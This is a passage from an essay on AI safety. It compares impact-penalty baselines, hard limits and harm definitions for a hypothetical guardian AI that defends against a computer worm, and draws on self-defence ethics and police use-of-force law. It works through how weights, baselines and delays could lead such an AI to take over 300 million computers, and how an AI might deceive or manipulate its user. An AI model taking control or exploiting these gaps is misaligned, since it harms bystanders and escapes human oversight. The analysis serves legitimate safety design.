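Their remedy is a more cautious form of imitation, which Cohen had developed with other colleagues. The AI considers every explanation of the agency's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those explanations assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks a person what to do.

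Suppose three explanations of an agency remain plausible.

| Explanation | Narrow | Wide | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| C | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Cautious imitation | 60% | 19% | 0% |

The cautious imitation asks for help the remaining 21% of the time. Under one plausible explanation, the agency would never take over, so takeover gets a probability of zero and an infinite penalty. If the true explanation is among those the AI keeps, any policy within a given distance of the cautious imitation is at least as close to the agency itself. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

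They also cite a proof that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitation, and Cohen and colleagues expect the method to perform only somewhat above human level. For a guardian, the timing of the requests is a bigger problem. Plausible explanations differ most on new emergencies, so the guardian would ask for help most often during an attack, when there may be no time for an answer.

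Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that, for impact penalties in general, a high penalty could be treated as a signal for the designer to give feedback instead of a reason for the AI to hold back. A guardian could then start with a defence that every explanation supports, and ask about anything more forceful while that defence is running.

### Comparing with an AI that always hands over

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, makes human control itself the reference. In Kosoy's framework, the AI can at each step either act or let the user act, and the baseline is an AI that always lets the user act. The *Hippocratic principle* then requires that the AI shouldn't make things worse than the user would have alone, judged by the user's own beliefs:

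average of max(0, *V*(user) − *V*(AI)) ≤ *ε*

*V*(user) is the value the user could expect without help in a possible world, *V*(AI) is the value if the AI acts, and *ε* is a small allowance. The average is over all the worlds the AI considers possible. Because the formula includes only losses, the AI can't use a benefit in one world to justify harm in another.

Kosoy's principle is therefore stricter than Marklund and colleagues' definition, which compares averages with the world without a guardian. In the earlier example, an immediate takeover leaves a future worth 1 instead of 7.8. If the chance of a catastrophe is 90%, Marklund and colleagues' definition counts this as an improvement. Under Kosoy's principle, the takeover loses 6.8 in the one world in ten where there was no threat. That is an average loss of 0.68 across all worlds, so the takeover fails for any small *ε*. A guardian that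 takes over only when the catastrophe is certain passes under both.

In Kosoy's illustration of how an AI could satisfy the principle, the user is trying to build a defence against a hostile AI, which is close to a guardian's work. The user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed alone and when they would expect to fail. The AI then acts for a short period, quantilizing among the things the user might have done, and hands control back. If the user's next report is more favourable, the AI repeats this. Over many rounds, it moves the project towards success through steps the user might have taken with luck.

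The short periods protect against an AI that gets hopeful reports by deceiving or manipulating the user. If the chance of that happening during one period is 0.1% without the AI, quantilizing with *q* = 0.1 raises it to at most 1%. The method relies on the user expecting to fail eventually but not soon, and Kosoy explicitly assumes that no attack is imminent. The method could help people prepare for a worm months in advance, but it would help much less once the worm is spreading.

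One commenter objected that chess programs win partly by making moves that people misjudge. Kosoy replied that a program using the method would still play much better than the user, though not as well as an unconstrained program. Kosoy accepted that such an AI might not be able to compete with an unconstrained hostile one, but a guardian may have to fight an AI of that kind.

### Three versions of the institution

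What a competent agency would do depends on the means designers assume it has. They could assume it has only its own means, its own plus the guardian's information, or its own plus the guardian's information and powers.

An agency limited to its own means may fail to stop the catastrophe. The worm case assumes that 40 million households lose power without the guardian, even though existing agencies issue warnings and disconnect what they can. Marklund and colleagues likewise include continuing human activity in their baseline value. If designers compare outcomes, this baseline therefore gives nearly the same result as the inaction baseline, and a successful rescue again counts as a huge impact. If they compare conduct, the guardian is penalized for using any technique the agency lacks, which may include every technique that works. This version suits familiar threats that agencies already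 defeat, where the guardian's main contribution is speed.

An agency with the guardian's information would know about the worm as early as the guardian does and which computers to protect, but it would have only its own tools and legal powers. Perhaps it could persuade network operators to patch 1 million computers and stop the worm 60% of the time. In those cases the baseline includes a working power supply and the million altered computers, so the guardian's narrow defence incurs no penalty, while the takeover incurs a large one.

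People can partly observe this version by giving a real agency the guardian's data in an exercise and recording what it does, or by looking at past operations in which agencies had good warning. But the designers must also decide how much time the imagined agency gets. A worm may spread in minutes, while officials may need a day to understand the data. If the designers grant them the day, the imagined agency has time that no real agency would have had. The data also comes from the guardian, so if the guardian exaggerates a threat, a forceful response can look like what any well-informed agency would choose.

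If the agency also has the guardian's powers, it can do whatever the guardian can, so the baseline no longer has to include the catastrophe. However, nobody has seen an agency that could take control of 300 million computers within an hour. How an agency behaves with ordinary powers is weak evidence of how it would behave with these, since people may act differently when they can do far more. An AI predicting the agency's conduct would be extrapolating to an unprecedented event, as in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

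The most promising answer is to have the agency make the decision instead of having the AI predict it. If there is time, the guardian can present its options and let officials choose, which is Kosoy's delegation with better tools. If there isn't, it can follow standing orders that officials wrote in advance, which might, for example, permit temporary patches during a fast attack but forbid lasting control. Officials can't foresee every threat, but people can read, debate and test standing orders before an emergency, which they can't do with a prediction of what an imaginary agency would have done.

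### Agencies that overreact

Real agencies sometimes use far too much force, and a reference policy based on their records would include those cases. Quantilizing would make them more frequent. If the agency in the table took over in 1% of cases instead of 0.1%, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do so 10% of the time, because the takeover ranks highest for stopping the worm. A guardian can also repeat a human mistake on a larger scale than any agency could.

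One reply is that the reference only needs to be reliable about the worst outcomes. Cohen and colleagues don't require the trusted people to be good in every respect, only to avoid the outcomes the designers want to prevent. An agency that often closes too many roads but would never seize permanent control of private computers still protects against a takeover. With KL divergence, any action the reference never takes has an infinite penalty. The guardian might inherit the agency's habit of closing too many roads, but that is tolerable compared with a takeover.

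The other reply relies on the word "competent". Designers can remove known overreactions from the records, or ask what a well-trained official would have done, much as courts judge a police officer's use of force against that of a "reasonable officer". This is sensible, but the reference then describes what agencies ought to do rather than what they do, so the designers have to answer Turner's question about how anyone knows what should happen. They can, however, answer it by criticizing actual cases, which is easier than writing a general formula for acceptable force.

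### Agencies that disagree

Competent agencies differ in their methods, their legal powers and how much risk they accept. Averaging their behavior gives the most aggressive one too much influence. If two of three agencies would never take over and the third would do so in 30% of cases, the average is 10%, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would take over every time.

The rule behind the cautious imitation can also apply to several real agencies, rather than to rival explanations of one. The guardian would give each action the lowest probability that any of the three agencies gives it, so the probability of the takeover would drop to zero. But if one agency always mounts the narrow defence and another always mounts the wide one, every action has a probability of zero, and the guardian can only ask for help. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen with their own imitation in an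 extreme case.

Agencies may agree more about limits than about methods. All three might reject lasting control of private computers but choose different defences. Designers could adopt every agency's prohibitions but take the method from only one, preferably the agency that would be legally responsible for the response. They should name that agency before an attack, as Chen's contract fixes its defaults in advance.

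## One defence scored against every baseline

Suppose the agency the designers named would only partly succeed against the worm, leaving 10 million households without power and altering 5 million computers. The competent-institution baseline is then (10, 5). The starting-state baseline is (0, 0), and the inaction baseline is (40, 0). At a 15% tolerance, the minimal-response baseline is (0, 1), the outcome of a successful narrow defence. In a single attack, the stepwise inaction baseline matches the inaction baseline because the guardian's latest action is also its first.

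As before, the penalty adds the difference in households to the difference in computers, with a weight of 1. For example, a successful wide defence ends at (0, 30), so its penalty under the competent-institution baseline is 10 + 25 = 35. Each cell shows the penalty if the defence works, followed in brackets by the average penalty, which allows for failure.

| Baseline | Standing by | Narrow | Wide | Takeover |
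|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state (0, 0) | 40 | 1 (5) | 30 (31.2) | 300 (300.04) |
| Inaction (40, 0) | 0 | 41 (37) | 70 (68.8) | 340 (339.96) |
| Minimal response (0, 1) | 41 | 0 (4) | 29 (30.2) | 299 (299.04) |
| Competent institution (10, 5) | 35 | 14 (16) | 35 (35.6) | 305 (305.02) |

Under the starting-state baseline, the narrow defence averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5 points, so the risk of failure raises its penalty. Under the inaction baseline, it averages 0.9 × 41 + 0.1 × 1 = 37 points, which is less than the 41-point penalty for succeeding.

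### The reward each defence needs

Let *r* be the reward for preventing the outage. A defence's expected score is its chance of success times *r*, minus its average penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the four scores are

- standing by: 0
- narrow: 0.9*r* − 37
- wide: 0.97*r* − 68.8
- takeover: 0.999*r* − 339.96

The narrow defence beats standing by once *r* exceeds 37/0.9, or about 41. The wide defence beats the narrow one once the extra 0.07*r* exceeds the extra penalty of 31.8, at an *r* of about 454. The takeover beats the wide defence once 0.029*r* exceeds 271.16, at an *r* of about 9,350. The same steps give the other rows.

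| Baseline | Defends above | Goes wide above | Takes over above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | any reward, even 0 | 374 | 9,270 |
| Inaction | 41 | 454 | 9,350 |
| Minimal response | any reward, even 0 | 374 | 9,270 |
| Competent institution | any reward, even 0 | 280 | 9,290 |

In this example, the baseline determines whether a guardian with a small reward acts at all, but it has little effect on how large a reward justifies a takeover. It has somewhat more effect on how large a reward justifies the wide defence. If the designers give 10 points for each million households, *r* is 400, and the guardian mounts the narrow defence under the inaction baseline and the wide defence under the other three.

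The takeover figures are so close because the baseline changes only what a rescue is worth. Under the inaction baseline, saving the households adds 40 points to the penalty, so a rescue that earns a reward of *r* is worth *r* − 40. Under the starting-state and minimal-response baselines, losing them adds 40 points, so the rescue is worth *r* + 40. Under the competent-institution baseline, the households add 10 points if the defence works and 30 if it fails, so the rescue is worth *r* + 20.

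The guardian weighs that adjusted reward against the number of computers it has to alter. The takeover alters 270 million more computers than the wide defence and is 2.9 percentage points more likely to succeed, and 270/0.029 is about 9,310. Every figure in the last column is 9,310 plus or minus the adjustment. No baseline can raise a figure above 9,350, because the households can shift the figure by at most 40 points and the extra computers can add at most 270 points to the penalty.

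A baseline can lower this figure a good deal, though. If the agency would have altered 100 million computers, the takeover would exceed the baseline by only 200 million, and the guardian would choose the takeover above about 4,460. The agency's 5 million altered computers have a smaller effect of the same kind, lowering the figure for the wide defence to 280.

### Choosing the weight

Doubling the penalty weight doubles every figure in the second table, so only the ratio of reward to weight matters. With a reward of 1,000 and the inaction baseline, the narrow defence scores best at weights between about 2.2 and 24.3, the wide defence between about 0.11 and 2.2, and the takeover below about 0.11. Some weights therefore make the narrow defence the best choice under the additive measure, whereas none did under Armstrong and Levinstein's own measure.

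Designers who lower the weight in fixed steps could still miss the range, as Lindner and colleagues warn. Suppose they start at 100 and subtract 25 each time. At 25 the guardian still does nothing, and at the next step the weight is 0 and it takes over. Halving the weight each time would reach the narrow defence at 12.5. But the designers can't know in advance that halving is gradual enough without a table of every option and its chance of success.

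*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a setting in which designers can calculate the weight in advance. A language-model agent chooses a series of software tools to reach a goal, and the penalty applies to risky tools. A safe path wins over a shorter path with one high-risk tool once the weight reaches

(length of safe path − length of risky path) / risk of the tool

In the paper's benchmark, no path has more than six steps and a high-risk tool has a risk score of 4. A safe path can therefore be at most five steps longer than a risky one, so a weight of 5/4 = 1.25 is always enough. The operator chooses the weight, but the risk scores are fixed and can be audited.

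This works because the advantage of taking the risky path has a known maximum. The guardian's equivalent is a cap on the reward. If *r* can never exceed 9,000, a weight of 1 rules out the takeover under all four baselines. But designers will probably want the reward to rise with the size of the catastrophe, and the same weight would permit the takeover if the catastrophe were large enough.

### A hard limit in place of a penalty

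Designers could instead set a maximum impact and let the guardian choose the most reliable option within it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for such limits in deep learning whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. A weight only sets how the task trades off against the requirement, so designers have to find the resulting level of compliance by trial. In one of the paper's tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 weights tried, which spanned six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. A method that keeps adjusting the weight during training, much as Overman and Bayati's does, reached the target at 15 of 20 settings.

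Some options never score best, whatever the weight. Suppose the guardian also had a medium defence that alters 20 million computers and works 93% of the time. Any reward large enough to justify the medium defence over the narrow one would also justify the wide one, which gains more reliability for each extra computer it alters. The medium defence would therefore never score best, but a guardian limited to altering 20 million computers would choose it. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in a simple problem with a continuous range of options, where every weight leads to one extreme or the other and the best solution within the limit lies in between.

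The choice of baseline matters much more for a limit than for a penalty. Nobody can guarantee that a defence will work, so suppose the limit applies to the outcome the guardian is aiming for. Under the inaction baseline, the limit must be at least 41 to allow the narrow defence. The rescued households use up 40 of that, which leaves room for 1 million altered computers. On a day without a threat, the baseline is (0, 0) and nobody needs rescuing, so the same limit permits 41 million altered computers, 40 million more than during an attack.

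Under the minimal-response baseline, a limit of 5 is enough. It allows the narrow defence, which has a deviation of 0, or 4 on average if the limit has to allow for failure. It rules out the wide defence, at 29, and the takeover, at 299. It also rules out standing by, at 41, so the guardian has to defend. On a quiet day, the minimal response is to do nothing, and the limit would still let the guardian alter up to 5 million computers.

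A limit of 5 allows the same defence under the starting-state baseline, but the guardian would then also have to keep everyone else's changes to the world within 5 points. Under the competent-institution baseline, the limit must be at least 14 to allow the narrow defence. A limit of 14 still rules out the wide defence and standing by, which each score 35.

The strictness of the figure of 5 depends on how much risk of a blackout people will tolerate. If they accept no more than a 1% chance, the minimal response is the takeover, and a limit of 5 points measured from there permits roughly 300 million altered computers. A fixed limit on the number of altered computers, whatever the threat, would not change with that tolerance.

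Limits have other disadvantages. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) consider them too inflexible as a general protection against side effects. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't break eggs for an omelette, however large the reward. The guardian has the same problem under the inaction baseline with any limit below 41. Unlike a penalty, which counts every computer, a limit also gives the guardian no reason to spare computers once it is within the limit. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold.

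Designers can use both a limit and a penalty weight. With the minimal-response baseline, a limit of 5 and a weight of 1, the guardian mounts the narrow defence at every reward, because no reward lets it exceed the limit. The limit is also easier to supervise. Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, while people can see and dispute any increase in a stated limit.

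There is some evidence that hard limits work on present-day AI agents. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), language models ordered stock, and some ordered far too much after running out. Capping orders at a fixed budget cut total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which already ordered sensibly. The study compared a limit with no limit, so it doesn't show that a limit is better than a penalty. But over-ordering after a shortage resembles the overreaction that people would fear from a guardian in an emergency.

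A third method, called *lexicographic* ordering, ranks the two aims instead of trading them off. The guardian first minimizes one quantity and uses the other only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares all three methods on an agent that must reach a target near an unsafe region. The lexicographic agent, which minimizes risk first, goes around the region. With a penalty, the agent takes a shortcut through part of it. With a hard limit, it may do either, depending on how much risk the limit allows.

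The guardian's choice depends on which of its two aims comes first. If preventing the blackout comes first, it takes over under every baseline, because taking over has the highest chance of success, 99.9%. If low impact comes first, it stands by under the inaction baseline, where standing by has a penalty of 0, and mounts the narrow defence under the other three.

### A new attack every day

Suppose a new worm arrives every day, and each narrow defence has to alter another million computers. As with the defence that needed hourly renewal, the stepwise inaction baseline without forecasts eventually gives a lower total penalty to a takeover that runs by itself. The narrow defences add 41 points a day and the takeover adds 340 points once, so the takeover has the lower total from the ninth day on, even though the narrow defences have altered only 9 million computers by then.

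Forecasts delay the point at which the takeover has the lower total penalty, but don't prevent it. Suppose each action's penalty is the sum of its differences from the default over ten days, assuming the guardian does nothing after the first day. The takeover's forecast differs by 340 points each day, so its penalty rises to 3,400. Each narrow defence adds 41 points for its first day and 1 point for each of the other nine, or 50 in total. The combined penalty for the narrow defences then exceeds the takeover's on the 69th day of attacks. A longer forecast delays this further, but never past the 340th day.

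A hard limit of 41 points a day would permit the narrow defence every time and rule out the takeover, however long the attacks lasted. But under the stepwise baseline, each day's default includes the changes already made, so the guardian could alter 41 million computers on each quiet day and pass 300 million on the eighth. At 5 million a day, it would reach 300 million in 60 days. The designers would also need to limit the running total.

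### How far the results depend on the numbers

With the additive measure, some of these results hold for any threat. The inaction baseline raises the reward a defence needs by the full size of the harm it prevents, while the starting-state baseline lowers it by the same amount. An impact limit high enough to allow a rescue under the inaction baseline also leaves that much room for needless changes when there is no threat.

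The large gap between defending and taking over comes from the invented success rates. Suppose a more capable worm defeats most limited defences, so the narrow one works 10% of the time and the wide one 20%. The takeover then scores best above about 298 under the starting-state baseline and 378 under the inaction baseline, instead of above 9,000. At a 15% tolerance, the takeover is also the minimal response, so it incurs no penalty under the minimal-response baseline.

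The weight given to a household relative to a computer matters just as much. So far a household without power has counted the same as one altered computer. If it counts for more than about 233 computers, the takeover has the lowest average penalty under the starting-state baseline even when the reward is zero, because its smaller risk of a blackout outweighs all the computers it alters. The same is true under the minimal-response baseline when the measure covers the whole state. At that weight, the inaction baseline keeps the guardian from acting until the reward passes about 9,300. The baseline then largely determines how far the guardian goes, as well as whether it acts.

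Besides the additive distance, Naiff and Goel describe a measure that counts only the largest single difference between two states. With that measure and the inaction baseline, a successful narrow defence and a successful wide one would both score 40, for the households, and the wide defence's extra computers would add nothing. The threshold above which the guardian chooses the wide defence would fall from 454 to about 51. Under the starting-state baseline, it would fall only from 374 to 363.

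Counting only losses, as relative reachability does, would remove most of the difference between the two inaction results and the other results. If the penalty counts households that lose power and computers the guardian alters, but not households that keep their power, the narrow defence has a penalty of 1 under the inaction baseline. The guardian would choose the narrow defence above a reward of about 1.1, the wide defence above 414 and takeover above 9,310.

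## Moral and legal reasoning about defensive force

A penalty that counts only losses is close to the ordinary idea of harm, which also has to be measured against a baseline. On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this account *counterfactual* because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the act. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned it into a formula for AI systems in *Counterfactual harm*.

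Their example is a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but everyone who dies after the first treatment would have died anyway. The second treatment kills some people who would have recovered without it, about one patient in ten. The formula for harm, given that the actual outcome is *y*, is

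harm = Σ *P*(*y*′) × max(0, *U*(*y*′) − *U*(*y*))

where *U* is the value of an outcome to the person, and *P*(*y*′) is the probability, given what actually happened, that a chosen *default action* would have led to *y*′ instead. If survival counts as 1 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. As in Kosoy's principle, gains in some cases can't cancel losses in others. The AI then maximizes *U* − *λ* × harm, where *λ* works like a penalty weight. With *λ* = 1, the treatments score 0.8 and 0.7.

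### Omissions and threats that would have happened anyway

The simple counterfactual account has trouble with omissions. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him.

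The account also fails to count harm that something else was about to cause. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp, mistaking it for a rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees, so the refugees are no worse off than they would have been, but the drone still harmed them. An impact penalty also misses harm of this kind when its baseline contains a disaster, as with the driver's spilled coffee.

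Richens and colleagues handle omissions by choosing a default action that suits the question. If a friend has no obligation to give Bob golf clubs, the default is that Bob doesn't get them. If Bob has already paid a shop for them, the default is that the clerk hands them over, and keeping them harms Bob. By this reasoning, a guardian AI is more like the clerk than the friend. People gave it a mandate to stop catastrophes and may have given up other protections because they rely on it, so failing to act would count as harm. This is an inference, since neither paper discusses guardian AIs.

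For threats that would have happened anyway, Richens and colleagues measure *direct harm*, which leaves out an action's effects through chosen causal paths. In the drone's case, it would leave out the fact that the bombing also prevented the rebels' attack.

Beckers and colleagues instead use a default *utility*, a level of well-being. An act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if the act, rather than some alternative, caused the worse outcome. To test for causation, they may hold some facts fixed as they actually turned out. The rebels in fact killed nobody in the camp. If that stays fixed and the drone doesn't drop its bombs, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. They call the harm *strict* if the alternative would not really have led to something even worse.

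### A swimmer with a broken arm

Suppose a rescuer saves a drowning swimmer but breaks the swimmer's arm. For the swimmer, drowning is worth 0, surviving with a broken arm 0.8, and surviving unhurt 1. The break was needless if the rescuer could have saved the swimmer by pulling more gently, and otherwise unavoidable. The two papers' definitions give these results.

| Definition | Default | Needless break | Unavoidable break |
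|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Standing by | 0 | 0 |
| Richens and colleagues | Careful rescue | 0.2 | – |
| Richens and colleagues, direct harm | Standing by | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Beckers and colleagues | A value of 1 | Strict harm | Harm, but not strict |
| Beckers and colleagues | A value of 0 | No harm | No harm |

Suppose a rescuer breaks a drowning swimmer's arm while saving them. If we compare the rescue with standing by, the rescuer did no harm, and the same would be true if the rescuer had also broken both the swimmer's legs. A measure of direct harm counts the broken arm, but gives the same result whether or not the rescuer could have avoided breaking it. Comparing the rescue with a careful one identifies the needless injury, but only if somebody has already worked out what a careful rescue would be.

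Beckers and colleagues' definition distinguishes the two cases if the default is that the swimmer is unhurt. If the rescuer had no gentler way to save the swimmer, the only alternative was to stand by, and the swimmer would have drowned. The rescuer can then admit the harm and justify it.

Beckers and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The human driver, Bob, may need 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, but a collision would have injured both drivers much more severely. If the car's only options were to hit the fence or do nothing, the harm isn't strict. Bob replies that he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If alerting him was a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The result therefore depends on who lists the options,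 and a guardian that left out the narrow defence could claim that altering 30 million computers, as the wide defence does, was unavoidable.

Each paper also objects to the other's approach. Beckers and colleagues point out that an agent who takes the default action can never do harm under Richens and colleagues' definition. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and causes a severe allergic reaction counts as having done no harm. The competent-institution baseline would similarly excuse a guardian for any damage it did while acting exactly as the agency would. Richens and colleagues answer that the right default in the doctor's case is no treatment, because the question is what harm the medicine did.

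Their own objection to Beckers and colleagues involves a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so no decision by the officer can save him. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier dies. Beckers and colleagues' definition still counts the officer's decision as harmful, because it allows the first sniper's inaction to stay fixed while the officer's decision changes.

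Neither paper offers a general rule for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. They consider this flexibility an advantage. For a guardian, it means people must decide what they are entitled to before the formula can measure whether they lost it.

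### Two tests with two baselines

Moral philosophers usually apply two tests to defensive force. *Proportionality* requires that the harm a defender causes not be excessive compared with the harm it averts. *Necessity* requires the defender not to use a more harmful means when a less harmful one would work. Jeff McMahan's *Proportionate Defense* explains that proportionality compares the defence with doing nothing to prevent the threat, while necessity compares it with other ways of preventing it. If killing somebody is the only way to stop them from giving you a vicious pinch, killing them is necessary but disproportionate, and therefore impermissible.

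These tests correspond closely to the two that a guardian's baseline must pass. Proportionality tests whether a defence is better than standing by, and necessity tests whether it does more than it needs to. This suggests that designers may need two baselines. They could use the world without the guardian to judge whether any defence is justified, provided their measure distinguishes better from worse. They could then use the minimal-response baseline to judge how much force is excessive.

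"Doing nothing" is as hard to define for a state considering war as it is for an AI. McMahan rejects the proposal to compare the war with whatever the state would most likely do otherwise. If it would otherwise commit genocide, any less harmful war would count as proportionate. A guardian AI whose default was an existing takeover would get the same kind of excuse. In *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion*, Mellow (2006) argues that the baseline needs moral qualifiers. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Thomas Hurka suggests comparing the war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted. McMahan objects that this can count irrelevant benefits. If the state would otherwise collect debts from poor countries, the benefit to those countries of not having to pay would help to justify killing bystanders in the war.

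McMahan proposes comparing only the relevant good and bad effects that the defence causes, rather than two "entire possible worlds". Measuring against the inaction baseline means comparing whole worlds, including whatever the rescued households do later. Under McMahan's approach, preventing the blackout would count in favour of the defence, and damage to people's computers would count against it. Somebody would still have to decide which effects are relevant.

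McMahan also divides proportionality according to who suffers the harm. *Narrow* proportionality applies to people who are liable to defensive harm, usually because they are responsible for a wrongful threat. *Wide* proportionality applies to everyone else. A defender may sometimes do an attacker more harm than the attacker threatened, but may harm a bystander only to prevent substantially greater harm to others. In the worm case, the worm's author is liable and the owners of the infected or vulnerable computers generally aren't. A penalty based on McMahan's distinction would therefore give much more weight to a bystander's computer than to the author's, while the additive measure weights them equally.

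### Choosing between defences that may fail

Judging whether defensive force is necessary is simple when every defence is certain to work. Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) examines what happens when defences differ in reliability. Suppose a defender can disarm an attacker, breaking her rib, with a 50% chance of success, or shoot her dead with a 90% chance. A rule that requires the least harmful option that could work would require disarming her even if the chance of success were only 10%, which gives almost no weight to the defender's life.

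Lazar considers requiring a sufficiently high chance of success and then choosing the least harmful option that meets it, as the minimal-response baseline does. He finds no good place to set the threshold. If the defender may insist on the best proportionate chance, the defender may kill the attacker to raise his chance of success from 85% to 90%. Allowing any option with a "similar" chance only creates another threshold that is just as hard to set. The worm case has the same problem, since a slightly lower tolerance can permit a takeover.

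Lazar's solution is to compare the options in pairs. For each more harmful option, the defender asks whether the extra protection for the victims justifies the extra risk of harm. Harm to bystanders weighs more than harm to the attacker. This is like setting an exchange rate between intrusion and risk, but Lazar doesn't assume a formula can supply the rate.

More than one option can satisfy necessity, as the narrow and wide defences both do at the earlier rate of 50 computers per additional household. Lazar would let the defender choose between the more effective option and the gentler one. People might not want to leave that choice to a guardian, and could require the gentler option unless they had authorised the other in advance.

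Lazar also offers a way to judge a defender who has no harmless option. In his example, an attacker is about to break the wrist of a defender who is standing on a pressure pad. If the defender keeps his foot on the pad, it will fire a lethal dart at the attacker. If he lifts his foot, another dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is necessary because it is the less harmful of his two options. But it is disproportionate, because proportionality compares it with doing no harm, even though the defender can't avoid harming the attacker. Lazar thinks the defender should lift his foot as the lesser wrong, but that this doesn't make the injury justified self-defence.

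A guardian that is already holding off an attack is in a similar position if every available action does damage. Its designers could still measure that damage against a world in which it did none, even though the guardian could not have brought that world about. The guardian would choose the least bad option, and people would treat the result as a failure that needs investigating, not as acceptable conduct.

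### The reasonable officer

American courts judge police force by what a reasonable officer might have done, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). The legal website FindLaw recounts that Graham, a diabetic, needed orange juice to prevent an insulin reaction. A friend drove him to a shop, but Graham saw a long queue and hurried out. Connor, a police officer, found this suspicious and followed them. FLETC, the US government's training centre for law enforcement, adds that officers ignored explanations that he was having an insulin reaction, and one thought he was drunk. Another officer then reported that nothing was wrong at the shop, and Graham later sued the police.

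The Supreme Court held that judges must assess force from "the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight, and sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this standard. The standard is objective. As FLETC explains, the test is whether a reasonable officer could have believed that the force was reasonable in the circumstances, regardless of whether Connor honestly believed that Graham was a shoplifter.

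Two reasonable officers could respond differently, so the standard allows a range of conduct. The competent-institution baseline could work the same way, with no penalty for any response within the range and a penalty that rises the further a response falls outside it. This would avoid averaging the responses of agencies that disagree.

But Chang (2022) notes in *Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer?* that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on how to apply the standard, and that critics consider it vague and too deferential to the police. A guardian trained on court decisions could learn that deference. A ruling that force was lawful also doesn't show that it was the best response.

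### How far back to look

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much of an encounter a court should examine. In April 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Felix told Barnes to get out of the car, but Barnes restarted it. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto its doorsill and, about two seconds later, fired the first of two shots inside. Barnes managed to stop the car but died, and his mother sued.

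The lower courts applied a *moment-of-threat* rule, looking only at whether Felix was in danger when he fired. They ruled for him because he was clinging to a moving car. *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* notes that both courts expressed concern about the rule but considered themselves bound by it.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. Judges must consider all the relevant circumstances, and this inquiry "has no time limit". The moment of the shooting will often matter most, but earlier events can affect how a reasonable officer would understand it, which can help either side. In an earlier case, the Court upheld shots fired at a car that had almost stopped, partly because its driver had spent the previous five minutes fleeing recklessly, sometimes at over 100 miles an hour.

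The Court did not decide whether Felix's shots were reasonable. It also left open whether an officer's own "creation of a dangerous situation" should count against him, so it did not rule on whether Felix's jump onto the doorsill was relevant.

The moment-of-threat rule resembles the stepwise inaction baseline. Both start from the present danger and leave out how the defender contributed to it. The stepwise baseline would compare shooting with not shooting when Felix was already on the doorsill of a moving car. The inaction baseline would be a world in which he had never stopped Barnes.

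The Court did not endorse the inaction baseline in *Barnes*, though. It required judges to use earlier events as evidence about the danger, and a guardian with a stepwise baseline can also do this by including everything it knows about an attacker's past behaviour in its forecast. The stepwise baseline leaves out the guardian's responsibility for creating the danger, which is the question the Court didn't answer.

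Philosophers disagree about whether the necessity of defensive force depends on how the defender lost other options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), revised in September 2026, describes a victim who destroys his own Taser and then can stop an attacker only by shooting him dead. Jonas Haeg distinguishes *ahistorical* necessity, which depends only on the options left, from *historical* necessity, which also depends on how the defender lost the others. Haeg would apply the ahistorical standard against culpable attackers and the historical one against people who pose a threat without being at fault. Even then, failing the historical standard makes a defence harder to justify but doesn't always make it wrong.

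The distinction matters for a guardian that acts late. Suppose the guardian detects the worm at noon, when the narrow defence has a 90% chance of success, but waits an hour, until only the takeover can work. The takeover is then the least harmful effective response, but it alters 299 million more computers than the guardian needed to alter at noon. Most of those computers belong to people who threatened nobody, and Haeg's reasons for considering the defender's history seem at least as strong for them as for a blameless attacker. Designers could therefore let the guardian choose the best response available at one o'clock but still penalize it for the delay.

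### A defender with more foresight and power

These standards developed around people with limited knowledge and strength, so applying them to a guardian is an inference. Some would become stricter. Lazar judges necessity by what a reasonable agent could know from the defender's evidence. If a hidden button under the defender's desk would raise a barrier, but he has no reason to suspect the button exists, shooting the attacker can still be necessary. A guardian might know about the button and so have fewer excuses for using force.

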